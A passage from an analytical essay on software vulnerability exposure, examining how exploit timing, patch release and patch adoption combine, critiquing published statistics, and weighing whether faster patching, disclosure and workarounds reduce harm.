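The curve is also wrong in the long run. It peaks at about 80% near day 442 and then falls, reaching 65% after three years, even though the share of flaws that have ever had an exploit cannot fall. This error does not affect the results for the first year, but it makes the formula unsuitable for estimating exposure over several years.

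Exploit writing had sped up well before 2022. Feutrill and colleagues found that the median delay fell from 296 days for flaws disclosed in 2005 to six days for those disclosed in 2018. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because they collected their data in July 2018, before any slow exploits for recent flaws could have appeared. Their median for the whole period was 47 days, close to the 48 days on Lohn and Jackson's curve. The baseline therefore describes an average of past years, and the rows with instant exploits may describe the present better.

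The 144-day adoption delay depends on which of two statistics from the same source is used. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed patches for ten Windows programs, including browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers. They grouped together flaws fixed by the same update. The 144-day figure comes from their finding that, for 54% of the groups, half of the computers had the patch within 100 days. They also reported a median of 45 days to reach that halfway mark, which would make the mean adoption delay about 65 days. The lower figure probably leaves out the groups that never reached halfway. With a 65-day delay, an exploit that appears five days after the fix gives an exposure of 60 days per system instead of 139.

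A single rate that fits the first half of adoption can also badly underestimate how long the slowest computers take to update. In the same data, patches for Google's Chrome browser, which updates itself, typically reached half of the vulnerable computers in 15 days. If the unpatched share had kept decaying exponentially, patches would have reached 90% in 50 days, but they took 246. Many of the late copies were probably installed but rarely opened.

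Lohn and Jackson treated the three delays as independent and acknowledged that this may be wrong. The assumption matters because they multiply averages. If half of all flaws have exploits on a given day and, on average, half of all systems are unpatched, multiplying gives an average of 25% of systems exploitable. The true figure is zero if everybody has patched exactly the flaws that have exploits, and 50% if nobody has patched those flaws.

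The evidence suggests that the delays affect each other. Li and Paxson found that developers had fixed 88% of high-severity flaws before disclosure but only 59% of low-severity ones, and that they fixed the remaining severe flaws faster too. Attacks also prompt people to patch. Adoption of a 2011 fix for a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player soon slowed, but Nappa and colleagues saw a second wave of patching begin ten days after a surge in attacks, when 86% of computers were still vulnerable. If people patch sooner when attackers are active, the model overstates exposure. But attackers may prefer flaws that owners are slow to patch, which would make the model understate it.

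There is also a problem with p, because Li and Paxson dated each fix by when it appeared in the project's public code, which can be weeks before users get a version to install. More than half of the fixes appeared there over a week before disclosure, so an attacker watching the code could have started before disclosure too, as may have happened with Log4j. Some fixes also have to pass through several organisations before they reach users. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked Linux kernel fixes as they moved into Google's Android kernels. In 79 of the 201 cases with a measurable delay, the Android version still lacked the fix after 30 days. For a phone's owner, p is the day the last organisation in the chain releases the fix.

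AI may also have changed which step is slowest. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Anthropic used AI to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. Only 75 had a patch by 22 May 2026, and several maintainers asked for the reports to come more slowly. Lohn and Jackson's Weibull curve cannot reflect this backlog because they fitted it to data from Li and Paxson that end in December 2016. In the formula, a late patch adds exposure only from the day attackers have an exploit. A flaw that stays secret until it is patched therefore adds no exposure, but attackers with similar tools may find it too.

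### Backlogs and changing numbers of attackers

Both models treat each flaw in isolation, so β stays the same however many patches arrive at once. In practice, the same staff have to deal with all of them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations that can fix only so many flaws at a time and sort them less well when overloaded. In this model, finding flaws faster is not enough to protect an organisation, because the unfixed ones pile up.

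Both models also count every exploitable day equally, although Schneier's curve gave much more weight to the days after an attack tool appeared. The simplest model can be adapted to danger that changes steadily. If an exploit and a fix appear on the same day and the danger of an unpatched system grows at a rate g per day, the exposure weighted by danger is 1/(β − g), as long as g is smaller than β. With a mean adoption delay of 144 days and danger growing by 0.5% a day, the weighted exposure is 514 instead of 144. At about 0.7% a day, the danger grows as fast as owners patch, and the total grows without limit.

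The risk that attackers exploit a flaw can also fall over time. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) recommends modeling this risk with a Weibull curve whose shape parameter is between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5, the risk on day 90 is about a tenth of the risk on day 1. A falling risk gives more weight to the first days after disclosure and less to the long tail of unpatched systems, which would make a quick patch more valuable than in Lohn and Jackson's comparison.

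Cosandal and colleagues combined a growing number of attackers with a queue of flaws waiting for repair. In their main model, each active attacker draws in others, carries out an attack and leaves. Defenders have to discover a flaw before it joins the queue. The average number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their patching capacity minus the arrival rate of new flaws. Otherwise, a few flaws that go unrepaired for unusually long collect so many attacks that the average is infinite. If only one defensive step is too slow, speeding up the other leaves the average infinite.

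Their numerical example uses invented rates. Attackers grow at 0.15 per unit of time, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and clear the queue at 0.20, and each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. The researchers then assume that AI doubles the strength of both sides. Discovery rises to 0.50 and queue clearance to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.55, and the average number of attacks per flaw becomes infinite.

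The result depends on doubling only the rate at which attackers draw in others. Because the rate at which attackers finish and leave stays the same, net growth more than triples. If attackers also left twice as fast, net growth would be 0.30, below both defensive rates, and the average would stay finite.

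## What measurements of patching and exploitation show

Researchers have measured all three inputs of the exposure formula: when an exploit appears, when the vendor releases a fix, and how fast owners install it. Their figures for when an exploit appears range from a week before the patch to more than 600 days after disclosure, mostly because they counted different flaws and could find different dates.

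### When exploits appear

Exploits are easiest to date when their code has been published. In 2006 Frei and colleagues collected discovery, disclosure, exploit and patch dates for more than 14,000 flaws. A later study by Frei's group measured the gap between the arrival of exploits and patches, using about 27,000 flaws disclosed over a decade. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe this gap as systematic.

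In a 2020 analysis, Householder and colleagues looked for public exploit code for 75,807 flaws with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known flaw, and found it for 3,164. The median time to publication was two days but the mean was 91, so the slower half must have averaged at least 180 days. An administrator who planned around the mean would be far too late for half of these flaws, while planning around the median would mean overlooking old flaws whose exploits have yet to appear.

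Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured a similar interval in November 2026 and found a median of 610 days. They started from flaws that attackers are known to have used, and they could only see exploits in the Exploit-DB archive or in the Telegram channels they monitor. If someone had published an exploit elsewhere years earlier, their data would not include that date.

Public exploit code also does not reliably predict attacks. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, studied flaws disclosed in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 72% of those with public exploit code or a proof of concept had no known exploitation. Attackers used a flaw in a WordPress payments plugin soon after an exploit came out. They took much longer to use a flaw in Fortinet's firewall software because a reliable attack had to get past several memory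 protections, even though exploits and press attention came immediately. If x in the formula is the day attackers have an exploit that works on real systems, the date exploit code is published can be earlier or later than x.

Attacks that begin before disclosure are harder to find. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched security records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, these attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. With even a hundredfold increase, about as many attacks would occur in the first three days after disclosure as in the 312 days before it. The period before disclosure would then account for most of the system-days but a much smaller share of the attacks. The sample is small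 and includes only zero-days that someone later recognised.

### A mean that fell below zero

The most quoted series on exploit timing comes from Mandiant. It averages the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, counting exploitation before the patch as negative. Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws* gives averages of 63 days for 2018 to 2019, 44 for 2020 to early 2021, and 32 for 2021 to 2022. The mean for 2023 was five days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

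In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its annual report, Kutscher takes the last figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is probably right, but it was already true when the mean was 44 days. Zero-days made up 61% of the flaws in that earlier sample, 62% in the next one and 70% of the 138 flaws from 2023. The mean stayed positive because the remaining flaws were exploited slowly. It could therefore have fallen below zero in 2024 without any change for the typical exploited flaw.

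The mean time from patch to exploitation can also fall without attackers getting faster, if zero-days become a larger share of the vulnerabilities counted. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 40 days after it. The mean is +10 days with equal numbers of each, but −2 days with 70 zero-days and 30 n-days.

Such a shift cannot explain the whole series. The share of zero-days hardly changed between the samples with means of 44 and 32 days, so Mandiant's researchers concluded that exploitation really was speeding up. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted fewer zero-days in 2024 (78) and 2025 (90) than in 2023 (100). Faster exploitation of n-days, exploitation of zero-days longer before a patch, or fewer n-days in the sample could each have lowered the mean in 2024 and 2025.

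Better investigation would have the same effect. If investigators discovered that attackers had used one zero-day for 30 months, like the longest case in Bilge and Dumitraş's data, the mean of a 138-flaw sample would drop by more than six days, unless the calculation excluded extreme cases. Many of the dates are also rough. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that Mandiant calls its figures conservative because victims rarely publish the date of first exploitation, and some give only the month or quarter.

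A negative mean covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are rare. Tenable's *Cyber Risk Lurks in the Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* found documented exploitation for 314 of the 63,862 CVEs disclosed between January 2024 and September 2025, or 0.5%.

Patches can still help after attackers have started exploiting a flaw, because most victims of a popular exploit are hit later. The three flaws that Mandiant met most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups exploited one of them, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server, before the patches came out in late July, and three more groups did so afterwards. Several espionage groups began using a flaw in SAP's business software only after the patch. The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing governments found that most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 had started as zero-days. But Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's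 Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) also quotes their finding that attackers have the most success within two years of disclosure.

Three numbers would be more useful than the single mean: the share of zero-days, their median lead over the patch, and the median delay for n-days. Mandiant's 2023 analysis came close to providing these. Besides the 70% share of zero-days, it reported that attackers were most likely to exploit n-days within a month of the patch and had exploited nearly all of them within six months.

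Rapid7, another security company, reports the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. That median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in 2025. A single extreme case can't change a median much, and this one moved in the same direction as Mandiant's series. But the median would also fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers were no quicker to exploit them.

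### What the open records can confirm

Mandiant's reports contain averages but not the dates for individual flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to do the calculation from public records in which every date has a traceable source. Of the 3,758 exploited flaws in their database on 3 November 2026, only 590 (15.7%) also had a dated record of a patch, and 532 of those dates came from Red Hat and Microsoft. Many other records mention a fix without giving its date.

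| | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Evidence of exploitation | 3,758 |
| Dated patch evidence as well | 590 |
| Left after removing days when a catalogue added a backlog | 455 |
| Patch evidence came first | 307 |
| Both on the same day, order unknown | 89 |
| Exploitation evidence came first | 59 |

Backlogs matter because a catalogue can add years of old cases at once. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the first day of its catalogue, and none of those entries shows when the attacks began.

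In the 59 remaining cases, the patch followed the exploitation evidence by a median of 7.6 days. The middle half of the gaps fell between 3.8 and 22.4 days, and the longest was 489 days. The median is close to Mandiant's seven days only by coincidence, because Mandiant averages zero-days and n-days together, while the 7.6 days cover only cases where exploitation appears to have come first. The dates also contain two errors that distort the gap in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. For 50 of the 59 cases, the exploitation date is the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which makes the gap look too short. For 42, the patch date is the day Red Hat released its own package, sometimes long after the original project had fixed the flaw, which makes the gap look too long.

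Among the pairs whose order is known, exploitation came first in 16%, compared with Mandiant's 70% for 2023. Late recording of exploitation can explain much of the difference. If attackers exploit a flaw a week before the patch and a catalogue lists it a week after, the flaw appears in the records as an n-day. Catalogue listings supplied 2,401 of the 3,756 usable exploitation dates, and only 875 came from sensors such as honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks directly. The public records therefore neither confirm nor refute a mean of −7 days, and a single snapshot cannot show the trend.

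An earlier run shows how labeling errors can distort these figures. On 28 October the same database appeared to hold 5,620 exploited flaws, 458 of them exploited before disclosure. But 2,225 of the exploitation dates (40%) were really the days on which Exploit-DB had published exploit code. The program that collected these entries had no category for proofs of concept, so it recorded them as attacks. Correcting the labels reduced the number of exploited flaws to 3,574 and the number exploited before disclosure to 86. The median gap between exploitation and a later patch fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days.

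The second error was subtler. In one catalogue, 375 entries had a listing date identical, to the second, to the CVE record's publication time. Taken at face value, these dates raised the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, and most of the added flaws appeared to precede disclosure by only a fraction of a second. The formulas were correct throughout. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find the mistakes because each date was linked to its source record, but readers of a published average have no such links.

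### "28% exploited within a day"

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 159 flaws whose first public evidence of exploitation appeared between January and March 2025 (Garrity, *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation*). For 28.3% of these (45 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025*, 2025), the evidence came out less than a day after the CVE record. People often cite this figure as the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within 24 hours of disclosure, but it covers only flaws with published evidence of exploitation.

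The 28% is therefore a share of the 159 flaws already known to be exploited. Even a VulnCheck press release omits that restriction, stating that "28% of CVEs are exploited within the first 24 hours of disclosure". Tenable's total works out at about 9,100 new CVEs per quarter, so the 45 flaws exploited within a day would be roughly one in 200 of them.

Even with the right denominator, the figure does not measure how fast attackers react to an announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure*, on VulnCheck's next report, explains that the fastest group includes flaws exploited before disclosure. When a vendor announces a flaw, its patch and ongoing attacks on the same day, the flaw goes into this group even if attackers had been using it for months.

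The rest of the sample gets less attention. Another 14 flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of disclosure, and another 45 within a year. Of the remaining 55, at most three lacked a usable publication date, so at least 52 were first reported as exploited more than a year after disclosure. That is more than the number first reported as exploited within a day.

VulnCheck's share for the whole first half of 2025 was 32.1% of 432 flaws, up from 23.6% in 2024. This may well be a real acceleration, but the totals also depend on which flaws VulnCheck counts in each quarter. Its original count for the last quarter of 2024 was 190, including 39 older WordPress flaws that had only just received CVE numbers. Without those, the count was 151. The count for the first quarter of 2025 was a decrease from 190 but an increase from 151.

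### From the first fix to a version users can install

Figures for how long vendors take to release a fix also depend on which flaws are counted. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and Paxson for the finding that 26.4% of flaws remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. That percentage almost certainly refers only to flaws that had no patch at disclosure. Those made up only about 22% of all flaws, so 26.4% of all flaws could not still have been unpatched 30 days later. The curve that Lohn and Jackson fitted to the flaws without a patch at disclosure also shows 26% of them still unpatched on day 30. This would be about 6% of all flaws.

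Sridharkumar and colleagues also studied flaws whose earliest development record on the code-hosting site GitHub was at least a year older than the public disclosure. These made up about 15% of the 20,951 flaws with GitHub records, and the researchers examined 94 of them by hand. The median time to patch was nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days. Developers had often repaired the flaw quickly without telling anyone, so users had no particular reason to update, while anyone reading the code could see the change.

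Users may wait much longer for a release they can install. In *CVE Breadcrumbs*, Garcia, Lee and colleagues (2025) scanned 24,285 Apache software libraries and found 1,285 known flaws. The median time from disclosure to the first release without the flaw was 117 days. Half of the flaws on Lohn and Jackson's curve have a patch within about ten days, but that curve uses the dates when fixes entered the public code, while Garcia and colleagues used the dates of published releases. Some of the libraries also matter little, such as the package of example programs that had the longest delay, almost twelve years.

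*Aftershock* followed 17 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, after AI agents had built working Android exploits for them. Each fix had to enter the monthly branches of Google's Android kernel and then phone firmware. The researchers counted each flaw on each branch as a separate case. The median delay was 21.5 days in the 201 cases where they could measure a completed delay.

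Those are only the cases that got a fix. In 196 others, the branch still had no fix when the study ended or Google stopped supporting it, and these had been open for a median of 147 days. Counting both groups raises the median to at least 71.4 days, which is a lower bound because some of the delays had not ended.

Google's own Pixel phones took far longer to get fixes, with a median of 181 days between the Linux fix and the first repaired firmware. That median comes from only eight pairs of a flaw and a phone model, though all eight took more than 60 days. Another nine pairs still had no fix after a median of 154 days. The median for the eight fixed pairs falls only to 149.5 days when measured from the publication of the CVE record instead of the Linux fix.

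Regular updates did not prevent the delay. One fix was available in a newer kernel branch from 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older branch until at least 15 September. It received two kernel updates in that time, but neither contained the fix.

### How fast owners install fixes

Rescorla's 2003 study of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is one of the early measurements of patch adoption. Rescorla repeatedly checked web servers that had been vulnerable when a serious flaw became public in July 2002. Two weeks later, more than two thirds were still vulnerable. At a constant adoption rate, that means an average delay of more than 34 days.

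Nappa and colleagues' study of Windows programs, the source of Lohn and Jackson's 144-day delay, covered 1,593 flaws. Sridharkumar and colleagues cite another of its findings, that when several programs share the same flawed code, vendors release their fixes a median of 11 days and a maximum of 118 days apart. These figures measure the time between releases, not how quickly users install them. An owner who promptly updates the first program remains exposed through the second until that is patched too.

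More recent figures come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19-year history. CyberScoop reports that the study's more than 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days.

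*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days for the same year, unchanged from before. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells vulnerability management and supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. The two medians probably measure different things. Qualys counts instances (one flaw on one machine), while Verizon's figure is for a flaw that an organisation has "fully patched". A company that repairs most of its servers in nine days and the last one after six weeks would be consistent with both medians.

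Abbasi attributes the decline to volume. Organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number of instances in Qualys's records grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Some of that growth may reflect more monitored machines. Owners fixed 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw, but the share fixed by then fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. A constant adoption rate β cannot represent this overload. Abbasi also argues that only automated repair, which Qualys offers, could close the gap, and that more staff or tools of the usual kind could not. The records cannot establish this, because they show how many repairs were made but not how many people made them.

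Qualys also counted how many instances of a flaw were still open each week after CISA listed it. After 28 days, 35% were open, compared with 27% a year earlier. About 9% seemed unlikely ever to be closed. A mean adoption delay of 144 days would have left 82% open on day 28, so owners patch these flaws much faster than that. This is expected, because a government agency has publicly marked these flaws as under attack, and owners probably patch other flaws more slowly.

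These percentages allow a rough estimate of average exposure in the first year after the listing. Suppose owners had fixed 12% of the instances before the listing, 9% stay open all year, and the remaining 79% follow the exponential curve. For 35% to be open on day 28, the 79% must have a mean delay of about 25 days. They then add 20 days to the average exposure, and the 9% add 33. Halving the mean delay of the 79% would cut average exposure by 10 days, while repairing the 9% at the original pace of the 79% would cut it by about 31.

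## Whether faster patching reduces harm

Exposure counts the days on which attackers could break in, while harm depends on what they do with those days. To conclude that a shorter window means less harm, one needs four premises that the exposure formula does not contain:

1. Releasing a fix does not itself help attackers.
2. Each fix leaves fewer flaws for attackers to use.
3. Fixes work and cost little to install.
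4. Attackers break in through flaws that patches can close.

All four have serious critics, but some of their objections apply only to looking for flaws or publishing them, and don't weaken the case for installing patches quickly.

### What a patch reveals

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program before and after its patch, as may have happened with Log4j. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers did this even with closed-source programs, whose vendors release only machine code. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues presented software that compared Microsoft programs before and after an update and automatically produced exploits for five of them. They warned that, because Windows Update delivered patches gradually, attackers who received a patch early could use it to attack people still waiting for it.

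With open-source software, attackers often don't have to wait for a release. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose CVE records link to a fix on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the fix entered the public code before the CVE record came out. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147.

These figures probably overstate how often the fix was the first public sign of a flaw, because CVE records tend to appear late. Li and Paxson searched advisories and mailing lists for the earliest mention of each flaw in their own sample, and found that this mention preceded the CVE record by a median of 27 days. Just under 70% of fixes still came before the earliest mention.

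Tran and colleagues also tested whether language models could turn a fix into a proof of concept without a description of the flaw. On 190 JavaScript flaws, a plain request to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 19.5% of cases. The same request to the newer Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 77.9%, and the researchers' method of learning from failed attempts raised this to 85.3%. The average cost per flaw never exceeded 25 cents. The test covered only five common types of flaw, and a proof of concept is not yet a reliable attack on a real system. But most of the improvement came from switching to a newer model, so success rates will probably keep rising without further work on the method.

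The simple exposure formula shows what follows. Suppose attackers learn of a flaw only from its patch and then need d days to build an exploit. The exploit date x is then always p + d, and the exposure per system is

(1/β) × exp(−βd)

Average exposure does not depend on the release date p. Releasing the patch a month sooner moves the exposure forward by a month without reducing it. When exploits come faster, exposure rises most, in relative terms, among owners who patch quickly. If d falls from 30 days to zero, average exposure rises from half a day to 10 days among owners with a mean delay of 10 days, but only from 117 to 144 days among owners with a mean delay of 144. Owners who never install the patch would have been safer if the vendor had released nothing.

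Keeping a flaw secret protects people only while no attacker knows about it, and a vendor can rarely be sure of that. In Mandiant's sample of exploited flaws from 2023, attackers had used 70% before a patch existed. The patches for those flaws may have helped imitators, but the first attackers exploited the flaws without them.

Rescorla suggested that closed-source vendors might also hide security fixes in regular service releases, though he did not know whether attackers would find them anyway. Open-source projects cannot easily do this because their changes are public. In *Detecting "0-Day" Vulnerability*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019) recommend that users of open-source programs move to each new version immediately, which installs security fixes whether or not anyone has announced them. A fix can therefore help attackers, but in most cases the remedy is to install fixes faster rather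 than delay their release.

### Whether flaws run out

Rescorla's objection goes further by questioning whether researchers should look for flaws at all. His argument begins with a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else seems to know about.

If the researcher discloses it, some owners will be slow to patch and attackers will break into their systems. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there may never be any break-ins. But an attacker may find the same flaw, use it privately at a cost of C_priv, and eventually be noticed, after which the public break-ins follow as well. With a probability r that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

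r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla had no direct measurements of r, so he inferred it from how quickly the number of undiscovered flaws in a program falls. If researchers had already found most of a program's flaws, new reports should become rarer as it ages. If reports keep arriving at the same rate, a very large number of flaws must remain, and two people are unlikely to find the same one.

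Rescorla looked at one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no statistically significant decline in the rate at which people found flaws in any of them. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by when they first appeared in a released product. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws produced a downward trend, but the method exaggerates it because recent programs have not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. Even with the exaggerated trend, finding half of the flaws takes years. Rescorla gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted curve implies 2.8.

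Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually rediscovered every flaw, most people would prefer a break-in in several years to one today. Economists express this preference as a discount rate. At 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more damage when an attacker finds it first. At 12% a year, the flaw must do at least 52% more damage. Rescorla thought such differences unlikely, partly because some observers believed that private exploits leaked within about a month.

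That last assumption now looks weak, since the zero-day attacks in Bilge and Dumitraş's data lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. But attacks surged after disclosure, which supports Rescorla's view that C_pub is the larger harm.

In *Milk or Wine*, the best-known reply, Ozment and Schechter studied depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They started from a version released in May 1998 and traced each flaw through the project's records to find when it had entered the code. Of the flaws already present in that version, people reported 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model fitted to the reports, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end.

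Depletion was slow even in OpenBSD, where half of the original flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter believed they saw a decline where Rescorla had not because their dates were more precise. But the main error in Rescorla's database made flaws look younger than they were, which by his own account should have made the decline look steeper. OpenBSD's unusual care may be a better explanation, and in that case the result is weak evidence about ordinary programs.

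Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter could not measure the effort behind the reports, and some evidence suggests that effort affects the count. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell in proportion to the number of people writing them.

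In a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser, covering 1,893 flaws in total. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, which supports the idea that old code runs out of flaws, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. A product that keeps growing can therefore gain new flaws while its old ones run out.

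Even if the OpenBSD estimate is correct, it does not show that disclosure reduces harm. If a flaw has a 68% chance of being rediscovered within seven and a half years, and every rediscoverer is an attacker, disclosure reduces harm only if private exploitation does at least 48% as much harm as public exploitation. Nobody has measured that ratio. AI may also have raised the chance of rediscovery, because attackers and defenders who run similar tools on the same code are more likely to find the same flaws than people who read it by hand.

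Rescorla's argument gives no reason to patch slowly. He pointed out that automatic patching would lower C_pub and make disclosure easier to justify. Suppose C_priv is 25 and faster installation cuts C_pub from 100 to 20. The minimum probability of rediscovery needed to justify disclosure falls from 80% to 44%. He also accepted that disclosure helps immediately when attackers are already using a flaw. Closing such a flaw prevents harm however many others remain, unless the attackers can switch to another just as easily.

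### When the patch is faulty

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated the fear of a faulty patch as a rational reason to wait and tried to work out how long. The chance that a patch has an undiscovered fault falls as other people try it, while the chance of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. Their rule is to install the patch on the first day t when

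p_fail(t) × R + I ≤ p_breach(t) × B

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, R is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, I is the cost of installing the patch, p_breach is the chance of a break-in without the patch, and B is the cost of recovering from a break-in.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 112 patches for flaws catalogued between 1999 and 2001. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%), and three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the problems with the original patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Discoveries slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they suggested installing patches at one of those points. They had no comparable data for p_breach and left each administrator to estimate it.

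Their rule finds the day when the two risks are equal, but the total risk is usually lowest on a different day. To minimise the total, an administrator should wait only as long as each extra day reduces the expected loss from faulty patches by more than it increases the expected loss from break-ins. Suppose that 18% of patches are faulty, that half of the remaining faults are discovered every 17 days, and that a break-in causes five times the loss of a faulty patch. If the chance of a break-in grows by 0.1 percentage points a day, the two risks are equal around day 18, but the total is lowest around day 9. If it grows by more than about 0.15 points a day, the total is lowest when the administrator patches immediately.

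The advice to wait 10 or 30 days is therefore less sound today for flaws that attackers are likely to use, since exploitation now often begins before the patch is released or within days of it. For an obscure flaw on a well-protected machine, waiting can still be the better choice by the same calculation. Waiting also depends on other people patching first, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

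A patch can also install without trouble but leave the flaw open. Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete. They based this on a close reading of 50 flaws that had needed further changes more than a day after the first fix. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and had broken something in 17. They could find a later change only if its description mentioned the original fix or the flaw's CVE number, so the true rate is probably higher.

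Incomplete fixes can matter more than slow installation. If attackers knew about the remaining hole for the half year that a correction typically takes, a 7% rate of incomplete fixes would add about 13 days of exposure per flaw on average, even for an owner who installed every patch immediately. That is more than the 10 days a fairly prompt owner adds by waiting to install.

Pressure to release patches sooner could make this worse. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, read the bug reports for 21 flaws in open-source programs and found that nine took between two and six attempts to fix. For one flaw in the file-transfer server ProFTPD, the last of five attempts came 96 days after the first, and a tester was still finding bugs near the end. If the project had released its first attempt, it would have recorded a short time to patch even though the flaw was probably still open.

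### Attacks that patches cannot stop

Patching does not stop an attacker who gets in some other way. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) tested how much this matters for "advanced persistent threats", the well-organised and often state-backed groups that many companies assume they cannot keep out. They drew on more than 500 reports to list about 350 campaigns by 86 such groups between 2008 and 2020. Most campaigns that exploited software used flaws that were already public.

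They then simulated companies with different habits of updating five Windows products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player. For each month, they checked whether an active campaign could exploit the version a company had installed. Companies that waited one month to update had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of companies that updated immediately, and those that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds.

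An odds ratio overstates the difference if it is read as a ratio of probabilities. Di Tizio and colleagues found that campaigns could still compromise a company that updated immediately in 14% to 33% of cases. Multiplying the odds by 4.9 raises a 14% probability to 44%, which is about three times as high. Updating a month sooner therefore still had a large benefit, even against attackers with a reputation for using secret exploits.

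The simulation also suggests that a company could get much of this benefit with far fewer updates. A company that installed only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws would need 12% of all updates, and its odds of compromise would not differ significantly from those of a company that installed every version. This weakens the objection that patching involves too much testing and disruption, because most of both came from updates that made little difference to these attacks.

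The percentages cover only campaigns that exploited a known software flaw. The reports include 162 such campaigns and 190 that apparently did not exploit one. At least 130 of those 190 used spear phishing, a message written to trick a particular person into opening a file or revealing a password. Faster updates would have done little against them. The simulation also replays past attacks, so a group that finds one flaw patched cannot try another or send a phishing email instead. For both reasons, total break-ins would fall by less than the odds suggest. However, the share of attacks that patches can stop may have grown since 2020, because exploited flaws recently overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network in Verizon's data.

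A patch also cannot stop attacks that happen before it exists. Huang and colleagues looked at 131 flaws in five open-source programs and found that patches came an average of 52 days after disclosure. During that time, owners can sometimes use a workaround, switching off the feature that contains the flaw. For example, when researchers announced the Stagefright flaw in Android phones in 2015, owners could block the worst attacks by turning off automatic media downloads in messages.

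Huang and colleagues found a setting that could turn off the vulnerable code for only a quarter of the flaws they checked, and the setting often disabled more than necessary. One workaround for the web server lighttpd switched off every form of login, although the flaw affected only one. Their tool, Talos, adds a switch for individual functions within a program. When an owner turns a function off, the program runs its existing error-handling code in place of the vulnerable code.

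Talos blocked all 11 real flaws on which its designers tested it, and they estimated that it could block about 75% of potential flaws. In more than a quarter of those cases, however, the program would lose more functionality than it would with an ordinary workaround, so Talos could block only about 54% of potential flaws without a greater loss. Talos can also make a program crash, which its designers considered better than letting an attacker take control. For an owner who can do without the affected function, a workaround ends the exposure before the vendor finishes the patch.

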